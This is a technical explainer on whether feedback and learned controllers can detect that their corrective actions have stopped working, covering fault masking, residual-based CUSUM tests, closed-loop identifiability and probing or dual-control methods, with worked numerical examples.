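# Whether learned controllers can detect when their own corrective action has stopped working

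## What it means for a corrective action to stop working

A feedback controller is a device, program or person that keeps some quantity near a goal by measuring it and acting on the difference. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room this way, and an autopilot controls the heading of an aircraft. Controllers depend on their actions having roughly the same effect as before, but that effect can change during operation if a valve sticks, ice forms on a wing, or a software update alters what a command does. Corrections may then do little or nothing, or increase the error they are meant to remove. Control engineers call the detection of such changes fault detection. Machine learning has many names for detecting change, and *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) lists several, including context, change-point, domain-shift,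 out-of-distribution, novelty and task detection.

### The feedback loop

Lecture notes from the University of Illinois define the standard terms. The plant is the system under control. Sensors measure the quantity of interest, actuators act on the plant, and the controller uses a control law to turn sensor signals into actuator signals. The loop closes because the plant's response changes the next measurement. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a standard textbook, describes corrective action as a response to the gap between a signal's actual and desired values, which can keep a system working even when its own parameters change. That tolerance is a large part of why engineers use feedback, but it also makes it difficult to detect when corrective action has stopped working, because a loop that tolerates a change may show little outward sign of it.

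Cruise control is an example of this. Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, simulate a car holding 20 metres per second when the road begins to climb at 4 degrees. The controller opens the throttle from 0.17 to almost full. The car slows by less than 1 metre per second and is back at its set speed after 20 seconds. The hill is therefore obvious from the throttle position but barely noticeable from the speed.

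### A one-line model

A very small model is enough to work out most of what follows. Let x(t) be the deviation from the goal at step t, and u(t) the corrective action:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + noise of variance 1

The number b is the control effectiveness, that is, how far and in which direction the plant responds to one unit of action. The controller applies u = -k·x, a push against the deviation and in proportion to it. Take a = 1, so that a deviation left alone neither grows nor shrinks, with b = 1 and k = 0.5. Substituting the control law into the first equation gives

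x(t+1) = (a - b·k)·x(t) + noise

and everything about the loop's behaviour now hangs on the factor a - b·k. A factor between -1 and 1 makes deviations die away. The variance v of x then settles where one more step leaves it unchanged, at v = (a - b·k)²·v + 1, which gives v = 1 / (1 - (a - b·k)²).

| b | Factor a - b·k | A deviation of 10 after three steps, noise aside | Long-run variance of x |
|---|---|---|---|
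| 1 (healthy) | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 4.2 | 2.29 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | none; it grows by 1 at every step |
| -1 | 1.5 | 33.75 | none; it more than doubles at every step |

The second row deserves a second look. Half of the actuator's strength has gone, yet the standard deviation of x rises only from 1.15 to 1.51, less than a third. Engineers call this masking: the feedback hides the fault by correcting for its effects. The lower rows are harder to overlook. Ten steps after the correction disappears, the standard deviation is about 3.4 and x wanders with nothing to pull it back. Ten steps after a reversal it is about 84. (Too much effectiveness also does harm. With these settings the loop is stable for any b between 0 and 4, and beyond 4 each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove.)

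### How corrections fail

Most engineering work on actuator faults concerns weakened and lost corrections. *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control* (Stolte, 2021) surveys 172 publications on road vehicles. It reports that several researchers model the input that reaches the vehicle as the intended input times an effectiveness factor between 0 and 1, plus an additive fault. A factor of 0.5 with no additive fault halves the input, as in the second row of the table. Of the surveyed publications, 66 deal with a drive or brake actuator that delivers no torque and 54 with one whose torque range has shrunk.

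A correction can be lost in two ways. *An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) distinguishes an outage, where the actuator is gone, from a stuck fault, where it freezes at some value and ignores later commands. A stuck actuator is usually worse because it keeps pushing. In the running example, an action frozen at 0.5 moves x by 0.5 in the same direction at every step. In both cases the command no longer reaches the plant, as *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025) points out for the valves of a heavy wheeled robot. *Exponential Auto-Tuning Fault-Tolerant Control of N Degrees-of-Freedom Manipulators Subject to Torque Constraints* (2023), on robot arms, treats complete loss as a fault that no control strategy can compensate for, so the actuator must be repaired or replaced, or another one added. Detection matters most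 for such faults, because someone has to learn of the fault before any of that can happen.

An effectiveness factor that runs from 0 to 1 can't represent reversal, in which the corrective action pushes in the wrong direction. Reversal does occur in practice, for instance when a mechanic connects an aircraft's controls the wrong way round. The control law then does more harm as the error grows, because it responds to a larger error with a larger push in the wrong direction.

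In saturation, the actuator still works but has reached its limit. Suppose the action in the running example cannot exceed 1 in size. A deviation of 10 calls for a push of 5, but the actuator delivers only 1, and commanding more has no effect. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) describe a cruise-controlled car climbing a 6-degree slope, which is steep enough to keep the throttle fully open. They describe the feedback loop as broken for as long as the throttle stays there.

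Cruise control includes an integral term, a running sum of past errors, which lets it remove a steady error on a long hill. While the throttle is at its limit, the error persists and the sum keeps growing, which is called integrator windup. In the simulation, the hill begins at 5 seconds and the car regains its set speed at 25 seconds, but by then the sum is so large that the controller still commands more than full throttle. The car overshoots, and its speed doesn't settle until 40 seconds. The usual remedy, anti-windup, computes the difference between the commanded throttle and what a model of the actuator allows, and feeds that difference back to shrink the sum. The difference acts as a saturation detector, since it is zero in normal running and non-zero at the limit. But it depends on the modelled limit, so if the throttle jammed half open, the difference would stay at zero until the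 command exceeded full throttle.

Finally, the correction may work as well as before, but the disturbance has grown. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a disturbance as an unknown and uncontrolled input acting on a system, such as a hill. In the running example, a steady push of 2 per step leaves x hovering around 4 instead of 0, even though each unit of action has its usual effect and x would grow without bound if the action stopped. A noisier environment is harder to distinguish from a weaker correction. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 1.71 while b stays at 1, the variance of x becomes 2.29, the same as when b halves. The average size of the error can't separate these two situations, although a mechanic inspecting the actuator would find a fault only when b has halved.

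All of these can happen suddenly or gradually. *Fault Diagnosis in Information-Poor Systems* uses the standard terms, "abrupt" for a sudden change and "incipient" for a gradual degradation.

### Sensor faults and changed goals

Two other events can be mistaken for a failing correction. The first is a measurement fault. If the sensor in the running example has a constant error of +3, the controller will hold the reading around 0 and the true deviation around -3. The correction still works, but it steers to the wrong place. If the sensor instead shows only half of the true deviation, the controller applies half the push it should, so the factor becomes 0.75, just as when b halves, and the true variance rises to 2.29. The variance of the readings, however, falls to 0.57, which makes the loop look steadier than a healthy one. If the sensor freezes, no action changes the reading, which is easy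 to mistake for a dead actuator in a log of commands and readings.

The second is a new goal. When a driver raises the set speed from 20 to 25 metres per second, the error jumps by 5 metres per second and the throttle opens wide, even though nothing is wrong with the car. A monitor that receives only the error would raise a false alarm, which it could avoid if it also received the set speed.

### Kinds of learned controller

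The controller described so far follows a rule that its designer fixed in advance. A learned controller takes part of its behaviour from data, and it matters which data it learns from and when it learns.

An adaptive controller keeps updating its estimates during operation. In the running example, it could estimate b from its past actions and their results, and set k to 0.5 divided by that estimate. If b halves and the estimate halves too, k rises to 1 and the factor returns to 0.5. This process is circular, because the controller's parameters affect which states the plant visits, and those states supply the data for the next parameter change. *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator* (2026) treats this circularity as a feedback loop in its own right.

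Other controllers finish learning before deployment. In reinforcement learning, a policy (the function from observations to actions, usually a neural network) improves by trial and error against a reward, mostly in simulation, and engineers often then freeze its weights. A frozen policy with memory can still change its behaviour because its input includes recent actions and their results. Some policies also receive information about faults directly. The aircraft policies in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receive six numbers that encode whether each aileron and the rudder is stuck, and at what angle. The paper assumes that these numbers are available in flight, for example from a separate diagnosis module, and suggests estimating them from the aircraft's state and control history as an alternative. If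 such a policy flies well with a jammed rudder, this is evidence of how it handles a known fault but doesn't show that it can detect one.

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy demonstrations, usually a person's. Once the policy is deployed, its own actions determine which states it reaches. If its corrections stop working, it may drift into situations that no demonstrator visited, where it has no training data to guide it.

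A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. It writes a command, receives the result as text, and writes the next command. The plant may be a code repository or a website, and the corrective action may be an edit, a retry or a reworded search. There is seldom a number like b to estimate, but the same question applies because a retry can lose its effect just as a rudder can. Practised human operators, such as pilots, also count as learned controllers because their control law comes from experience.

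### Compensation, detection, diagnosis and response

A controller can survive a fault without detecting it. In the running example, the fixed controller with k = 0.5 makes no estimates and has no memory, but it still keeps x within reasonable bounds after b halves. This is compensation, meaning that performance holds up whether or not the change is detected.

Detection is a usable decision that something has changed. The engineering literature has long treated it as optional. *A survey of modularized backstepping control design approaches to nonlinear ODE systems* (2023) describes two directions in fault-tolerant control. One runs a bank of monitors, each producing a residual for a particular possible failure. A residual is the difference between what a model predicts and what the sensors measure. The other direction adapts "without explicit failure detection" and has a simpler structure.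 That simplicity is an advantage, and adaptation alone may be enough for a weakened actuator. But when a fault worsens beyond what adaptation can compensate for, there will have been no warning.

Diagnosis goes further than detection and identifies what has changed. IFAC's definition includes the kind, size, location and time of a fault. An alarm on the variance of x detects a change without diagnosing it, because a halved b and a noisier environment trigger it equally. The controller in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) also works without a diagnosis, adding corrections to a frozen policy only after a sustained drop in performance. In tests on simulated walking and running bodies, actuator faults, altered dynamics and altered surroundings could all cause that drop. The corrections still improved performance, so recovery does not always need a diagnosis. However,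 the guarantees for the redesigned control laws in *An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems* require the correct location and type of the fault.

A correct diagnosis must still be followed by a response, such as switching to a spare, changing the plan, stopping, or calling a person. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) proposes a way to measure and attribute deviations in deployed reinforcement-learning agents. It defines the interface through which a response would act, but states that the control law for that response does not yet exist.

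### Measuring a detector

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, and detection delay is the time from a change to the first alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever x is more than three standard deviations from zero, as measured in the healthy loop. If the noise is normally distributed, about one healthy reading in 370 will trigger a false alarm. With a threshold of two standard deviations, the monitor detects a real fault sooner, but about one healthy reading in 22 triggers a false alarm. A detection delay therefore means very little without a false-alarm rate, because any detector can be fast if it is allowed enough false alarms.

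Much of the machine-learning literature instead reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a detector gives a random abnormal case a higher score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In the running example, if the score is the size of a single reading of x, the AUROC between the healthy loop and the loop with b halved is only about 0.58, though scores that pool many readings can do better.

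AUROC makes detectors easy to compare because it needs no choice of threshold, but it leaves out when a detector raises an alarm and how rare abnormal runs are, both of which matter to an operator. A detector that scores whole episodes after they end can reach an AUROC of 1.0 and still be useless for stopping a fall. Even if a monitor catches 90% of abnormal runs and flags only 5% of normal ones, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real on a machine where one run in a thousand is abnormal.

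## What a controller can infer from its own inputs and outputs

An alarm on the size of x doesn't use the controller's record of its own commands. With that record and a model of the plant, the controller can work out what each command should have done. Model-based fault detection uses this to predict the next measurement, subtracts the prediction from the sensor reading, accumulates the differences over time, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

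### Predicting and subtracting

In the running example, the model of the healthy plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), plus noise that nobody can predict. The residual is therefore

r(t+1) = x(t+1) - x(t) - u(t)

As long as b is 1, the residual is only noise. If b changes to b', the residual becomes (b' - b)·u(t) plus noise, so it shifts in proportion to the action. For example, if x is 4 and the controller applies -2, the model predicts 2. A working actuator brings x to about 2, but a failed one leaves it at about 4, so the residual is about 2.

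The controller can also use the residual to distinguish a halved b from a noisier environment, which it could not do from the average size of the error. Extra noise enlarges the residual in both directions, whatever the controller is doing. A weakened actuator always shifts the residual against the push, so the residual becomes correlated with the action.

Most plants have quantities that no sensor measures, such as the internal temperature of a reactor, and these make prediction harder. One standard tool is the observer, a copy of the plant model that runs alongside the plant and receives the same commands. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (Esna Ashari and Feron, 2018) describes the simplest kind, in which the gap between the predicted and actual sensor readings serves both as the residual and as a correction that pulls the observer's estimate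 back towards the plant. The other common tool is the parity relation, an equation between recent inputs and outputs in which the unmeasured quantities cancel out. For a cart whose position y is measured but whose speed is not, and whose speed changes by u at each step, the speed cancels to leave y(t+2) - 2y(t+1) + y(t) - u(t), which should be zero.

*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) proves that, in a general linear feedback loop, faults act through the residual without changing the nominal response, so the residual is enough to detect them. However, unknown disturbances also act through the residual, so a non-zero residual does not by itself indicate a fault.

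### Accumulating the evidence

A single residual is weak evidence when the noise is as large as the shift. The oldest kind of test, the Shewhart chart from industrial quality control, compares each new observation with a limit and ignores everything before it. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, attribute the better-known alternative to Page. His cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total W:

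W(t) = max(0, W(t-1) + ℓ(t)), starting from W(0) = 0

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the latest observation is under the suspected fault than under healthy operation. For the running example it works out as

ℓ = δ·r - δ²/2, with δ = (b' - b)·u

where δ is the shift that the suspected fault would cause. In a healthy loop ℓ averages -δ²/2, so W keeps falling back to zero. After the fault it averages +δ²/2 and W climbs. Each step thus carries ((b' - b)·u)²/2 units of evidence. (Statisticians call this average the Kullback-Leibler divergence.) The max with zero matters too, because without it a long healthy period would build up a large negative total, and a later fault would have to cancel all of it before W could reach the threshold.

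The table shows the test over four steps with a dead actuator, starting just after a gust has pushed x to 4. The suspected fault is b' = 0, and the alarm threshold is 6.9.

| Step | x | u | Predicted next x | Measured next x | Residual | ℓ | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | -2.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.7 | -1.85 | 1.85 | 3.9 | 2.05 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.9 | -1.95 | 1.95 | 4.4 | 2.45 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
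| 4 | 4.4 | -2.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 7.9 |

The alarm triggers at the fourth step. If the actuator had been working and the noise had been the same, the first measurement would have been 1.7 and the residual -0.3, so ℓ would have been -2.6 and W would have stayed at zero.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with a change too small to see by eye. Their observations have a standard deviation of 1, and at sample 500 the mean moves from 0 to 0.1. With a threshold of 2, the test raises an alarm 60 samples after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it causes a false alarm at sample 112.

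### How long detection takes

Let G be the mean time between false alarms. As *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) sets out, G grows exponentially with the CUSUM threshold, whereas the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. A threshold of ln(G) is enough to keep false alarms at least G steps apart on average, and the delay is then about

ln(G) / (evidence per step)

No detector can do much better than this. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no procedure minimises the delay for every possible time of change at once. Lorden (1971) therefore considered the worst case, which is the average delay when the moment of change and the data before it are least favourable. He showed that Page's test attains the smallest possible worst-case delay as G grows. Xie and colleagues report that Pollak's milder definition of delay leads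 to the same leading term.

For G = 1000, ln(G) is 6.9, and the formula gives these delays for the running example:

| b after the change | Evidence per step | Steps to the alarm | Standard deviation of x by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | about 97 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.17 at first, then 0.125 more each step | about 10 | 3.4 |
| -1 | 0.67 at first, more than doubling each step | about 3 | 4.8 |

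The first row follows from the table of variances. With b at 0.5, x has a variance of 2.29, so u = -0.5x has a mean square of 0.57, and 0.5² × 0.57 / 2 is 0.07. In the other two rows x never settles, so the delay is the number of steps it takes for the average evidence to add up to 6.9. I calculated all three figures for this example as rough averages, and they are not published results. Lorden's theorem assumes independent observations with one distribution before the change and another after, but in a feedback loop the shift varies with the action.

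Severe failures are easier to detect than mild ones. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) gives the general rule that detection delay is inversely proportional to the information in each observation. In the running example, feedback widens the difference. When the actuator fails completely, the deviation grows, the controller pushes harder, and each harder push that has no effect is stronger evidence of failure than the last. But the damage grows along with the evidence, as the last column shows. When the actuator only weakens, masking keeps both the deviation and the actions small, so evidence accumulates slowly.

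Reducing false alarms delays detection most for the same mild faults. Raising G from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 2.3 to the threshold, which delays detection by about 32 steps if b has halved, but by only one or two if the actuator is dead or reversed.

These delays also depend on the designer having guessed b' correctly. A test designed for a dead actuator is useless if b has only halved. In that case, δ is -u while the residual averages -0.5u, so ℓ averages 0.5u² - 0.5u², which is zero, and W does not tend to climb. The opposite mistake adds little delay. A test designed for b' = 0.5 would still detect a dead actuator after about 11 steps instead of 10, and a reversed one after 4 instead of 3. A designer who doesn't know which failure to expect should therefore set the test for the mildest one worth catching.

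If u is zero, the controller gets no evidence of a change, because the shift (b' - b)·u is zero whatever b' is. An unused actuator can therefore fail without leaving a trace in the data, which makes the change dormant. A quieter environment doesn't help. If the noise in the running example had half its standard deviation, the deviations and actions would also halve, so the ratio of shift to noise, on which the evidence depends, would stay the same. Because evidence comes from acting, the main remedy is probing, the deliberate addition of a test input.

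### Masking and the effort behind a steady reading

Masking is much stronger when the controller includes an integral term, as cruise control does. Suppose a constant load pushes x up by 1 at every step. The integral term adjusts u until it reaches -1, which exactly cancels the load and returns x to an average of zero.

If b then halves, an action of -1 removes only half of the load, so x begins to rise and the integral term makes the action stronger. Once u reaches -2, the load is balanced again and the error returns to zero. If the integral term adds 0.1 times the summed error and there is no noise, x peaks at about 1.2 after five steps and is back within about 0.1 of zero after fifteen. That peak is no larger than the ordinary variation produced by noise of variance 1. After x recovers, the error looks the same as before the fault, but the effort stays doubled. The effort is therefore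 the signal to watch when checking whether the correction still works, and an operator whose display shows only x cannot see the change. The same pattern occurs in flight, where an autopilot can hold an aircraft steady with more and more control input.

A load makes detection easier for a monitor that also has the commands. If the model includes the load, the residual after the fault settles at (0.5 - 1) × (-2) = 1, and the cumulative-sum test takes about a dozen steps instead of 97, because the controller never stops using the actuator.

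The effort also shows how much correction is left. Suppose the effort is limited to 1.5 and the actuator gradually weakens. As b falls from 1 to 0.67, the effort rises from 1 to 1.5 and the average error stays near zero. Just below 0.67, the actuator can no longer balance the load, and x drifts away. A monitor that tracks only the error would register a sudden failure, even if the actuator had been weakening for months.

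Some design methods aim at this kind of tolerance. *Quantifying Maximum Actuator Degradation for a Given $H_2/H_{\infty}$ Performance* (2024) computes the feedback gains that meet a chosen performance target while allowing as much actuator degradation as possible. The better this works, the less anyone can learn about the actuators from performance alone. The method in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) hides the effects of faults more directly. An observer estimates the faults of a drone's actuators and sensors, and the controller subtracts the estimates from its commands and measurements. As the estimates converge, the effect of the faults on the closed loop disappears. A log of the estimates would still record a fault that is no longer visible in the flight path.

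Masking can also affect residuals. In a laboratory test, Esna Ashari and Feron flew a small helicopter rig with three degrees of freedom, using the feedback controller supplied with it. Ten seconds into the run, they scaled down its two command channels, one to 0.95 of its normal effect and the other to 0.3, while the detector continued to receive the original commands. Two of the three residuals from a simple observer changed clearly, but one of those changes vanished once the rig had settled. A monitor relying on that residual would have needed to raise its alarm during the transient. They also tested an unknown-input observer, which is designed to ignore chosen disturbances, and two of its three residuals settled at new values. The test covered only one rig and one combination of faults, so it shows that the choice of residual matters but doesn't measure how reliable either observer is.

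Rising effort is an ambiguous warning sign, because either a failing actuator or a larger load can cause it. If the actuator were healthy and the load had grown from 1 to 2, the controller would also settle at u = -2 with x around zero, and the average residual would again be 1. Similarly, cruise control opens a car's throttle further whether the engine is failing or the car is climbing a hill.

### Why the data may not identify the cause

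Even with no load, a fault can be impossible to identify from the loop's data. Under the original controller, u = -0.5x, a and b affect the data only through the factor a - b·k, which here is a - 0.5b. If b falls to 0.5 while a stays at 1, this factor becomes 0.75. It also becomes 0.75 if b stays at 1 while a rises to 1.25, so that deviations grow by a quarter at each step when left alone. With the same noise, every value of x and u is identical in the two cases. A residual test detects that something has changed, but no test can determine from these data whether a or b changed.

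This distinction affects how to respond. Suppose a mechanic switches off the corrective action for ten steps to inspect the actuator. A deviation of 10 stays at about 10 if a = 1, but grows to 93 if a = 1.25.

*Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) works through almost the same example. It shows that a whole line of pairs (a, b) fits the data equally well, and that knowing the controller's gain doesn't help. In the paper's field, system identification, researchers estimate models of plants from recorded inputs and outputs, and call a plant identifiable if enough data would lead to the right model. The paper also describes an even earlier error analysts can make, which is to correlate u with x without assuming which causes which, and so recover the inverse of the feedback law. In the running example x is always -2u, whether the actuator is healthy,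 weak or dead, so this analysis would return the controller's own rule and nothing about the plant.

In *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (1975), the same three researchers, Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, had derived necessary and sufficient conditions for identifiability in a large class of loops. These loops have a plant with one input and one output, feedback that is linear, constant and noise-free, and no signal added from outside. The running example belongs to this class and does not meet the conditions, and the same is true of its counterparts in other fields. For electrical loads on a power grid, *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) likewise states that identification is not feasible if the feedback is a constant gain and no external disturbance enters, so the feedback needs to be of sufficiently high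 order, which means it depends on enough past values.

An example shows why memory in the controller helps. Replace the control law by u(t) = -0.3x(t) - 0.2x(t-1). The loop becomes

x(t+1) = (a - 0.3b)·x(t) - 0.2b·x(t-1) + noise

and b now appears on its own in the second coefficient. If b halves, an analyst who fits the two coefficients finds 0.85 and -0.1. If a rises to 1.25 instead, they are 0.95 and -0.2.

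This works only if the plant itself does not depend on x(t-1). A healthy actuator, with b = 1, on a plant whose own dynamics are 1.15x(t) + 0.1x(t-1) would also give 0.85 and -0.1. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that, with linear, noise-free and constant feedback, other models with the same input-output behaviour always exist if the order of the plant is left open. Nobody can then tell from the data alone that the fitted model is the true one. Ruling out the alternatives requires other knowledge, such as the physics of the plant. In the simplest case, a is known. If an engineer is sure that a is still 1, a measured factor of 0.75 means that b is 0.5.

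The controller can also resolve the ambiguity by varying its control law. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, gives the calculation for the first-order plant, where two different gains give two equations with a single solution. In the running example, raising k from 0.5 to 1 changes the factor to 0.5 if b has halved but to 0.25 if a has risen, which distinguishes the two cases. Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström (1974), in *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control*, show that switching between enough linear controllers always makes a closed loop as identifiable as an open one, and that the number required depends only on the number of inputs and outputs. Two controllers suffice when there are as many inputs as outputs. Adding an external signal also works.

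Each time an adaptive controller changes k, it supplies some of the variation needed to estimate a and b separately. Once k settles, new data again determine only one combination of a and b, so a fault is hardest to diagnose when it occurs after a long calm period.

The problem takes another form in plants with several actuators. *Unidentifiability of System Dynamics* (2023) proves that the dynamics are unidentifiable when the inputs are always fixed combinations of a smaller number of signals. For example, if a ship's two engines always receive the same command, its speed depends only on their combined strength, and a controller cannot infer from the record of commands and speeds which engine has weakened. However, Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009), in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, found that identifying a plant with several inputs and outputs does not require exciting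 all of its reference signals, and gave conditions on the controller's complexity under which the estimate is unique.

### When the model is wrong or learned

Everything so far assumes that the model used to compute the residual is right. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* proves that a large class of faults has the same mathematical form as an error in the plant model. A residual test measures the mismatch between plant and model, but the size of that mismatch does not show whether the plant has changed or the model was wrong from the start.

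In the running example, suppose the model puts the healthy control effectiveness at m instead of the true value of 1, and the test looks for a fall to half of m. The total W climbs whenever the real effectiveness is below the midpoint between these two values, 0.75·m. If m is above 1.33, a healthy actuator is below the midpoint, and false alarms become frequent. If m is too low, detection slows. With m = 0.8, the average delay in detecting a halved b rises from about 97 steps to about 300. With m = 0.67, a halved actuator is at the midpoint, and W no longer tends to climb. A modest model error can therefore ruin a test for mild faults, although a reversed actuator would still be obvious.

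A model learned from the controller's own history can be wrong and still pass validation on held-out data, because those data come from the same controller. Data recorded under u = -0.5x fit the true values a = 1 and b = 1, but they fit a = 1.25 and b = 1.5 equally well, since both pairs give a - 0.5b = 0.5. A model with the second pair predicts perfectly on any amount of new data from that controller. If an engineer then raises the gain k from 0.5 to 1, the model predicts that each deviation will be multiplied by -0.25, but it actually goes to zero. Residuals then appear even though the plant has not changed.

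Models that keep learning during operation have the reverse problem, because they can learn the fault. After b halves, the model's estimate of b moves towards 0.5 and the residual shrinks. If each step closes 5% of the remaining gap, the residual provides only about 0.7 units of evidence however long the monitor runs, so it never reaches the alarm threshold of 6.9. If each step closes 0.5% of the gap, the total is about 7.2, which is barely enough. Gradual wear is worse, because the model can track it without ever producing a noticeable residual. A designer can avoid this by computing residuals from a frozen copy of the healthy model, or by setting an alarm on the estimate of b. The second option requires an explicit estimate of b, which an adaptive controller often has and a neural-network policy usually doesn't.

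Engineers can account for known model error when they set a detector's threshold. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (Riverso, Boem and colleagues, 2014) does this for large systems of coupled subsystems, such as power networks, in which a faulty subsystem is to be unplugged automatically. Each subsystem has its own detector, which recomputes its threshold at every step by adding up the largest effects that measurement errors, model errors and unknown influences from neighbouring subsystems could have on the residual. As long as the assumed bounds hold, a healthy subsystem never raises an alarm, but, as Riverso and colleagues acknowledge, the detector misses faults smaller than the uncertainty. Detection is guaranteed when the accumulated effect of the fault exceeds twice the threshold. The factor of two is needed because the uncertainty might cancel part of the fault's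 effect.

One part of this threshold is proportional to the size of the control input, because an error in the assumed strength of an actuator has a larger effect when the input is larger. Larger inputs therefore increase both the effect of an actuator fault and the threshold. Riverso and colleagues conclude that a larger input helps detection if it increases the fault signal more than the threshold, and harms detection otherwise.

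Suppose the noise in the running example never exceeds w in size, instead of being normally distributed, and the engineer knows b only to within some margin. A one-step threshold is then that margin times |u|, plus w. A halved actuator shifts the residual by 0.5·|u|, and detection is certain when this shift exceeds twice the threshold. With a margin of 0.1, twice the threshold is 0.2·|u| + 2w, so |u| must exceed about 6.7w. With a margin of 0.2, |u| must exceed 20w, which may be more than the actuator can deliver or the plant can tolerate. With a margin of 0.25, twice the threshold exceeds the shift for every value of |u|, so no action is large enough to make detection certain.

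## Probing and switching methods that test whether a correction still works

When a controller's data fit several explanations, it can change its own behaviour until only one still fits. It can probe, by adding a small test signal to its commands while keeping the same control law, or switch, by replacing the control law and observing the result. Both methods disturb the plant, so the practical question is how much disturbance is needed to tell the explanations apart.

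### Adding a test signal

In the running example, let the controller apply u = -0.5x + e, where e is a random test signal of variance s² that the controller generates and records. Without the signal, a halved actuator (a = 1, b = 0.5) and a less stable plant (a = 1.25, b = 1) produce identical data. With it, the loop becomes

x(t+1) = 0.75·x(t) + b·e(t) + noise

and b now appears on its own. The two explanations predict values of x that differ by 0.5·e, so each step yields s²/8 units of evidence on average. Collecting 6.9 units, which amounts to odds of about a thousand to one, takes the following number of steps:

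| Probe variance s² | Steps to separate the explanations | Extra variance of x if b has halved | Extra variance of x if b is still 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 221 | 6% | 25% |
| 1 | about 55 | 25% | 100% |

We calculated these figures for this example, and they are not published results. They show that a weak actuator also weakens the probe, so probing disturbs a healthy loop more than a faulty one, which is a reason not to probe all the time. A less disruptive approach is to use a residual test to detect a change, and to start the probe only after an alarm to identify what has changed.

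The number of steps times s² is about 55 in both rows, because the evidence depends on the total energy of the probe. A single pulse of 7.4 would provide as much evidence, but it would move x by 7.4 at once if the actuator were healthy.

Control engineers call an input persistently exciting if it keeps varying in enough ways for the data to determine every unknown parameter. In the running example, the input meets this requirement only with the probe, because plain feedback always sets u to -0.5x.

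### Probing as part of control

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum formalized the conflict between acting and learning around 1960. In his theory of dual control, an action moves the plant and also produces information that improves later actions, and the best action accounts for both effects.

A controller that ignores the second effect can stop learning altogether. Suppose b is equally likely to be 1 or -1. The action that minimises the expected square of the next deviation is -x·E[b]/E[b²], where E is the average over the possibilities. Here that action is zero, because a push in either direction is as likely to harm as to help. The controller does nothing, gets no evidence, and faces the same choice at the next step. A dual controller would push anyway. A push of about 1.9 separates the two possible outcomes by 3.8, which gives 6.9 units of evidence, and the controller can then correct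 in the right direction at every later step.

The exact solution is impractical to compute for most plants, because the controller's plan has to account for everything it might learn. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (Noom, Soloviev and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier calculation for the related problem of choosing diagnostic inputs. Computing the policy took 7.5 hours, with only three permitted input values and three small candidate models.

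Most work on active fault diagnosis therefore solves a simpler problem, finding the smallest test signal that distinguishes a healthy plant from a faulty one. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (Khandelwal, Weiland and Khalate, 2017) describes the version that Campbell and Nikoukhah published in 2004. Given one healthy model, one faulty model and known bounds on the uncertainty, it finds the smallest test signal that guarantees detection. In the running example, if the noise never exceeds w and the models are otherwise exact, an input just over 4w is enough to distinguish a halved actuator from a healthy one. Khandelwal and colleagues' own method handles several possible faults and computes the signal in advance. They designed it for devices such as piezoelectric actuators that also serve as sensors but can't do both at once, so it applies a short excitation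 and then measures the response.

A faulty actuator rarely has one known strength. In *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis*, Xu, Wan and colleagues (2024) let the strength of a failed actuator lie anywhere from 0 up to 1. They run one observer that assumes the plant is healthy and one for each actuator that might have failed. Each observer computes the set of readings that are possible under its assumption, and a reading outside that set rules the assumption out. They choose inputs that push these sets apart.

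Noom and colleagues tested probing on a simulated loop in which feedback made the candidate models hard to tell apart. The controller was designed for one of five very similar plants but was running another, whose two outputs had to follow targets of 3 and 5. Without an auxiliary input, the data were not enough to identify the true plant reliably. The researchers then let an algorithm vary the targets slightly, recomputing the variation at every step. Its total size was at most 0.05, less than 1% of the size of the targets. After 400 steps the probability of the correct model was close to 1, and the outputs still roughly followed their targets. This was a single proof-of-concept run, and the true plant was among the candidates. If a fault were not on the list, the algorithm could only choose a wrong model.

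The same paper shows why it helps to choose probes as the data arrive. In simulations of an uncontrolled plant, a test signal fixed in advance needed a median of 122 measurements, against about 55 for the paper's new methods. The fixed signal spent about a hundred steps at one frequency before trying the other, even when the first frequency was useless for the plant in question. (Under a different limit on the inputs, the medians were 119 and between 78 and 88.)

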